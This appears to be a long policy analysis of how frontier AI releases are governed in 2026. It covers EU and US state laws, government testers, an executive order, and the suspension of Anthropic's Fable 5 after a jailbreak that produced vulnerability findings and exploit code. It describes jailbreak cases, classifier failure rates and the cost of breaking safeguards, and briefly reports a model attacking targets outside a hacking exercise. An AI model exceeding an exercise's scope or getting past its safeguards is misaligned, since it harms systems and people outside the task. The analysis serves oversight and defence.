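Providers must give their reasons in a report to the AI Office, which can dispute them. But the AI Office does not approve the report, so a provider can submit it and launch the same day. The public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing.

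The Commission's strongest powers apply after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and its exemptions for open-source models do not extend to the duties on systemic risk. It therefore covers, in principle, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a very capable model for Europeans, though a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

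The AI Act allows much larger fines than California does. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion (an invented figure), the Act's maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect such a company's decision about when to launch.

### Secure defaults in law

The Cyber Resilience Act legally requires secure defaults, which the 2023 guidelines only recommended, for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must deliver these products in a secure configuration that users can restore later. Automatic security updates must be on by default where they suit the product, with an easy way to opt out. A manufacturer may agree on a different configuration with a business customer, but only for a product made to order.

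The law applies more clearly to a coding agent that people install on their computers than to a chatbot they use on a website. It covers remote processing only when a product depends on that processing and the manufacturer is responsible for it. A service that is only online generally falls under other EU rules. Free software that nobody sells is also largely exempt, so the law would leave out many hobby projects that people expose to the internet.

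The law's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will be hard to apply to AI. A manufacturer can patch a faulty line of code before selling a product, but prompt injection is a well-known attack that still sometimes succeeds against even the best models. If regulators counted it as a known vulnerability, no agent could go on sale, but if they ignored it, the law would not cover one of the main ways to attack an agent. It would be more workable to assess the settings around the model, such as its network access and permissions.

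Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

Britain's code, published in January 2025, has 13 principles. It asks developers to test all models, applications and systems before releasing them to operators or users, and recommends independent testers. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Neither the code nor the standard is compulsory, but a hospital or bank can require its suppliers by contract to meet the standard. Like the 2023 guidelines, both mainly concern attacks on the AI system, not attacks that people carry out with it.

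### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

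Under SB 53, the state can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives some legal force to policies that were once only promises. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to hold back even if other developers did not, but it would have made it illegal to break that promise without disclosing the change.

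New York came closer to letting the state block a release. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law more like California's, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

Federal legislation could weaken both laws. A bipartisan draft that appeared in Congress around the start of June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

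### Government testers

Laws that rely on a provider's own tests don't settle who checks those tests. In the United States, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has mainly done this work. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

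CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements are voluntary and give CAISI no veto, so a company can release a model even if CAISI warns that it is dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. The developers of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra published the institute's findings in their system cards, including some unflattering ones.

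The two governments cooperate through a network of ten members, which finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods make results easier to compare, but the guidance cannot make a company hand over a model.

CAISI has since become less visible. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI still published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. When the much more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November,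 the British institute published its findings under its own name alone.

The centre has also lost two directors since April. The first was fired within days of being hired, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now also runs the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money.

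It still publishes advice on how to test. On 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from a model, and asked for comments by 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" ("SI"), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Better guidance helps other testers, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe for a hospital to use.

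### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, notes that the change reportedly followed calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is short. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

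1. The government develops a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
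4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious problem. It sets no pass mark or approval procedure. One clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and another that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. CAISI's older agreements could still cover such a model if its developer had signed one.

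A public launch can be delayed by more than the 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the 30 days come before partners get early access, and that the public normally waits for both periods. If a developer used the full government period and then gave its partners 63 days of early access, as in Project Glasswing, the public would wait 93 days.

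Other parts of the order address the shortage of people to fix flaws. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, in voluntary cooperation with industry. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools and, where appropriate, the covered models. If the agencies carry out these measures, they could help those operators more than the review does.

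### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the voluntary framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On 26 June, 24 days after the order and two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced the model but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to release it to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

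OpenAI complied, but Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes the company as saying it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On the same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to provide Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. The delay was short compared with the 30 days in the order. It would be hard to show that it did OpenAI lasting damage or made anyone much safer, because the government has not published what it tested or found.

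The way the government made the request matters more than the length of the wait. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor's model out of public use. A firm in that position may treat a request as an order. No published procedure specified how long the wait would last or what would end it.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Only participating companies will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*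 (2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The NSA has a central part in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that at the end of August the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the documents. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the case in early September, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. Around the end of October, the White House's cyber office nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

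Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which models the framework covers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Such a ban would make the British institute much less useful. However, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a month after the framework was finished, so there was apparently no complete ban at that point.

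The order's definition of a covered model does not mention nationality, so the NSA could run its benchmark on a Chinese model. But early access depends on the developer offering it, and a Chinese company has little reason to give an American intelligence agency its model 30 days before launch. The government can download and test the weights once they are published, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can download them too.

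### Where American policy stands in December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on what the president called self-policing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

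An auditor could find that a company had skipped its own tests, but the accord does not ask the auditor to decide whether a model is safe to release. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Responsibility for advanced AI has thus shifted from the small technical centre that used to publish its findings towards the White House and the intelligence agencies.

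The federal government now has five ways to influence a release:

| Means | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI | Give government testers access before release | No veto, and no public reports on the results |
| Framework under the June order | Gives the government up to 30 days with a model before partners get it | Voluntary, with unpublished terms |
| Informal request | Delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 | A company can refuse, but may fear the consequences |
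| Export controls | Forced Fable 5 out of public use | A broad power that Congress did not design for reviewing AI models |
| September accord | Adds auditors and board committees | No legal penalty |

Export controls are the only government measure that has forced a company to withdraw a model. Other government measures depend on the company's consent, though the existence of export controls makes it harder for companies to refuse.

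### What a company might miss

The best argument for government review is that a company chooses its own tests and loses money when those tests delay a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by firms they select. Outside testers do find important problems. The British institute found a limited jailbreak for Fable 5 in only a few hours, and it saw Astra attack targets outside a hacking exercise.

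OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident also supports the argument. Its responders let the test continue, and an outside reviewer with no interest in finishing it might have stopped it. But a review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

A government can also know things that a company does not. For example, the NSA may know which foreign groups are looking for a particular kind of flaw, or which systems would be hardest to repair. This knowledge could justify a classified test alongside the developer's own.

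These are good reasons for the government to test models, but weaker reasons to let officials delay a launch. A company that receives a convincing warning may delay the launch voluntarily to protect its customers and avoid lawsuits. The power to stop a release is useful mainly when the company disagrees or does not care, and then someone has to judge whether the officials are right.

### Licensing without a licensing law

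Critics across the political spectrum object that the programme is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. The more left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in August, although it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

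An ordinary licensing law specifies who decides, on what grounds and by when, and lets rejected applicants appeal. American AI developers have none of these protections because they officially don't need a licence. The clause that rules out licensing was meant to protect them, but it also means that nobody has to write down the rules for refusing a release.

This makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public could not easily find out if it did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more immediate concern for smaller developers, which is critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

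The NSA's role creates a further problem because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds zero-days is useful for both. An agency with 30 days of exclusive access could be tempted to keep some of the flaws it finds for its own use. The order mentions conditions on how the government may use the models, but the framework is secret, so companies that do not take part cannot know how strict those conditions are.

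Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that saw the benchmark questions could train its model on them, and detailed results might help attackers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the trusted partners. The government could keep the benchmark questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the grounds for a delay and the number of models it has reviewed.

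### Who waits during the review

Under the order, the government gets a covered model before the partners who would use it to repair their software. If the partners have to wait 30 extra days for the model, their repairs are delayed too. As in the game by Landolt and colleagues, delaying attackers and defenders equally gives defenders no lead, except on any systems that the government fixes during its review.

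The wait does more harm when other developers are catching up. If open models are still four to seven months behind hosted ones at hacking, a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The government could avoid most of this harm by starting its review while the developer is still testing, which the order allows, or by giving a few defenders access to the model at the same time.

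Stratfor warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A 12-day delay is unlikely to have that effect, but repeated delays of unknown length might, because foreign customers such as hospitals want to know that a model they buy will stay available. Fable 5's suspension gave customers reason to worry about this, whether or not it was justified.

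Voluntary review also has the least effect on the models that are easiest to misuse. No American request could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reviewing American models is still useful because they usually reach a new level of ability first, but the government should also spend much of its effort testing foreign models quickly and telling defenders what to expect. The pause in CAISI's public reports makes it harder to inform defenders, even though a report on a model that is already public can hardly harm the developer's business secrets.

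### A power with limits

Critics of the current system disagree about whether the government should have the power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the classified benchmark as a foundation for a workable mandatory system, because it would finally give the government a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous.

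Such a law would be slower than a phone call to a chief executive, and Congress could write the threshold badly or keep it after it became obsolete. It would still improve on the arrangement of June 2026, in which officials could delay a model without explaining why and the company had no realistic way to object. A time limit would deal with part of the problem. For example, the developer could release the model if the government had not shown a court serious evidence of danger within 30 days.

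Government testers would also need enough staff to meet that deadline. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is smaller than that of many AI startups. Mandatory review by an overstretched office could cause long queues or superficial checks. Congress could start by giving CAISI a secure budget, a permanent director and a duty to publish, without having to settle whether anyone should have a veto.

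## What happens when a safeguard fails after release?

The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers three days after launching it and brought it back 19 days later with a stricter classifier. The company, the government and outside security experts disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the response.

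### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials, mainly about the abilities of advanced models in general.

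On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

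The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so vetted defenders lost a tool. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

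Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it missed would be too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success when the classifier blocks 99%, and about a 10% chance when it blocks 99.9%. Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attacker's account.

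The price was more false alarms in routine coding, which Anthropic partly corrected in September.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. CyberScoop reports that the administration feared people would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain the dangerous abilities Anthropic had warned about. Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks would appear very soon, so they worried about what others might get out of the model next as well as what Amazon had already got.

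Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its most capable models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution, while a more serious one unlocks harmful abilities.

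Many security experts agreed. Two days after the order, 54 of them wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, they argued that any secure coding assistant must be able to identify insecure code, and that rival models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed the letter.

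Some of the signatories worked for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in keeping access. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and had not signed, thought the government's reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaks were real. But he also thought cutting off access so suddenly created chaos.

Outsiders could not check the finding. Katie Moussouris, another signatory, said Amazon's paper was not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026).

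The comparison with other models is the best evidence on severity, because a jailbreak gives attackers little if they can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the letter's signatories independently made the same argument. The comparison is not evidence about whether a worse jailbreak would follow, as the officials feared. Their fear was reasonable, since the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch. But Anthropic had disclosed that progress on 9 June, and Amazon's finding added little to what had been disclosed.

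Anthropic had changed the safeguards by the time the government lifted the controls, so the decision does not show that the government accepted the company's view. However, Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the group modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate the severity of flaws.

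Anthropic published a fuller draft within days. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
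| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | A trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the provider has no quick way to block the jailbreak. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

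Anthropic uses the 2021 flaw Log4Shell to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity depends on what is already known. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from a model would rate CJS-0.

By Anthropic's account, other models could do the same work, so Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0. That is sensible, but the whole rating then depends on one comparison, which the developer may make itself. When a provider uses that comparison to justify leaving a model online, an outside tester should repeat it.

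Ratings can also fall without any improvement in a model's safeguards. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities would give attackers much less than it would have in June. The scale correctly reflects this, but someone who sees a series of low ratings could miss a growing total risk. Discoverability can change even faster, because a confidential technique may become public overnight.

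The proposal is less clear about what each level requires. In June Anthropic specified a response only for the most severe class, which it illustrated with a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It did not say which level would justify suspending a model, the question on which it and the government had disagreed. A more useful scheme would set a repair deadline for each level and name the level at which the provider must restrict access.

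The scale is not yet an agreed standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three scores in Anthropic's draft.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

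A provider has to learn of a jailbreak before it can repair the safeguard. Monitoring can reveal attacks that nobody reports, which is one reason Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company's alternative for customers who keep these records in their own cloud storage entered public testing in November.

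Outside researchers find other jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. The programme does not pay for reports, as a bug bounty would, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but objects that the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks, and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that produces help with biological weapons needs a reporting channel at least as much as one who finds a cyber jailbreak.

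Some reports of safeguard failures are inaccurate. According to Kovacs, Anthropic examined an earlier claim about Fable 5 and concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had used such a method to obtain truly dangerous material. A provider that changed its safeguards after every claim would needlessly block a lot of legitimate work.

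Once a provider confirms a jailbreak, it can suspend the accounts involved, retrain a classifier, switch off a feature or withdraw the model. Retraining a classifier leaves most users with a working product, but someone has to be available to start it. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Other developers' models may have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* reports that the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other flaws. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

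### When does an update need a new assessment?

A repair is an update that can cause new problems. Fable 5's new classifier changed how the product handled ordinary coding, though its name stayed the same. Changing a product's instructions can matter even more. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest that removing ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could be dangerous even if the model stayed the same.

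The 2023 guidelines recommend that providers treat major updates like new versions, but let them decide what counts as "major". METR found that nine of twelve developers' policies covered how often to evaluate models. OpenAI's policy also covers major changes to an existing product, while Anthropic's focuses on large gains in capability.

A test for greater capability misses some important changes. A provider could loosen a classifier and expose the public to far more risk without making the model more capable. A better rule would be to repeat every test whose result a change could affect.

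| Change | What might go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted classifier | An old jailbreak works again, or false alarms increase | Earlier jailbreaks and a sample of ordinary requests |
| New standard instructions | An agent exceeds its permissions more often | Prompt injection and tasks it cannot complete |
| New tool or wider access | The same mistake does more damage | Prompt injection and unauthorised actions, with the tool connected |
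| Further training | The model gains abilities or refuses less | The full security assessment |

For an urgent repair, the provider can run the most relevant tests first and finish the rest after deployment, because waiting for a full assessment would leave a known weakness open. A new tool is rarely urgent, so the provider can finish testing it before deployment.

Outsiders can help by testing successive models in the same way. Gray Swan runs private tests on each new release and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November, it estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Testing only at each release may miss changes made to a classifier between releases, so providers should also publish the dates of significant safeguard changes.

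### Was the suspension worth it?

Tests before release had given a fairly accurate picture of Fable 5. They had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, and Anthropic had warned that more jailbreaks would appear. Longer testing might have caught Amazon's technique, but researchers would probably have found another narrow jailbreak. Anthropic and the government had not agreed in advance how to respond to such a jailbreak.

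If every narrow jailbreak led to a suspension, no leading model could stay available. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The government had forced Fable 5, one of the better-protected models, offline, although FAR.AI tested it after its return and a failure matters more in a more capable model.

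Being able to withdraw a model is still valuable. If attackers were using a universal jailbreak against hospitals, each day the model was offline could prevent serious harm, and a developer can't withdraw published weights. The withdrawal in June could prevent much less harm, because weaker models could also do what Amazon had reported. For that small benefit, customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and even the first defenders to regain Mythos 5 had gone without it for two weeks.

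Officials may not have had a full comparison with other models when they acted. A pause of a few days to make that comparison would have been defensible, but the public evidence does not justify keeping the controls for 18 days. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in George W. Bush's administration, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process and technical grounds for decisions.

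The order barred foreigners from the whole model, so Anthropic could not use a narrower response, such as sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. That could have kept most of the product running. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could have preserved access for Americans, but a hospital in Germany would still have lost the model. Customers who depend on a hosted model should therefore have a second one tested and ready to use.
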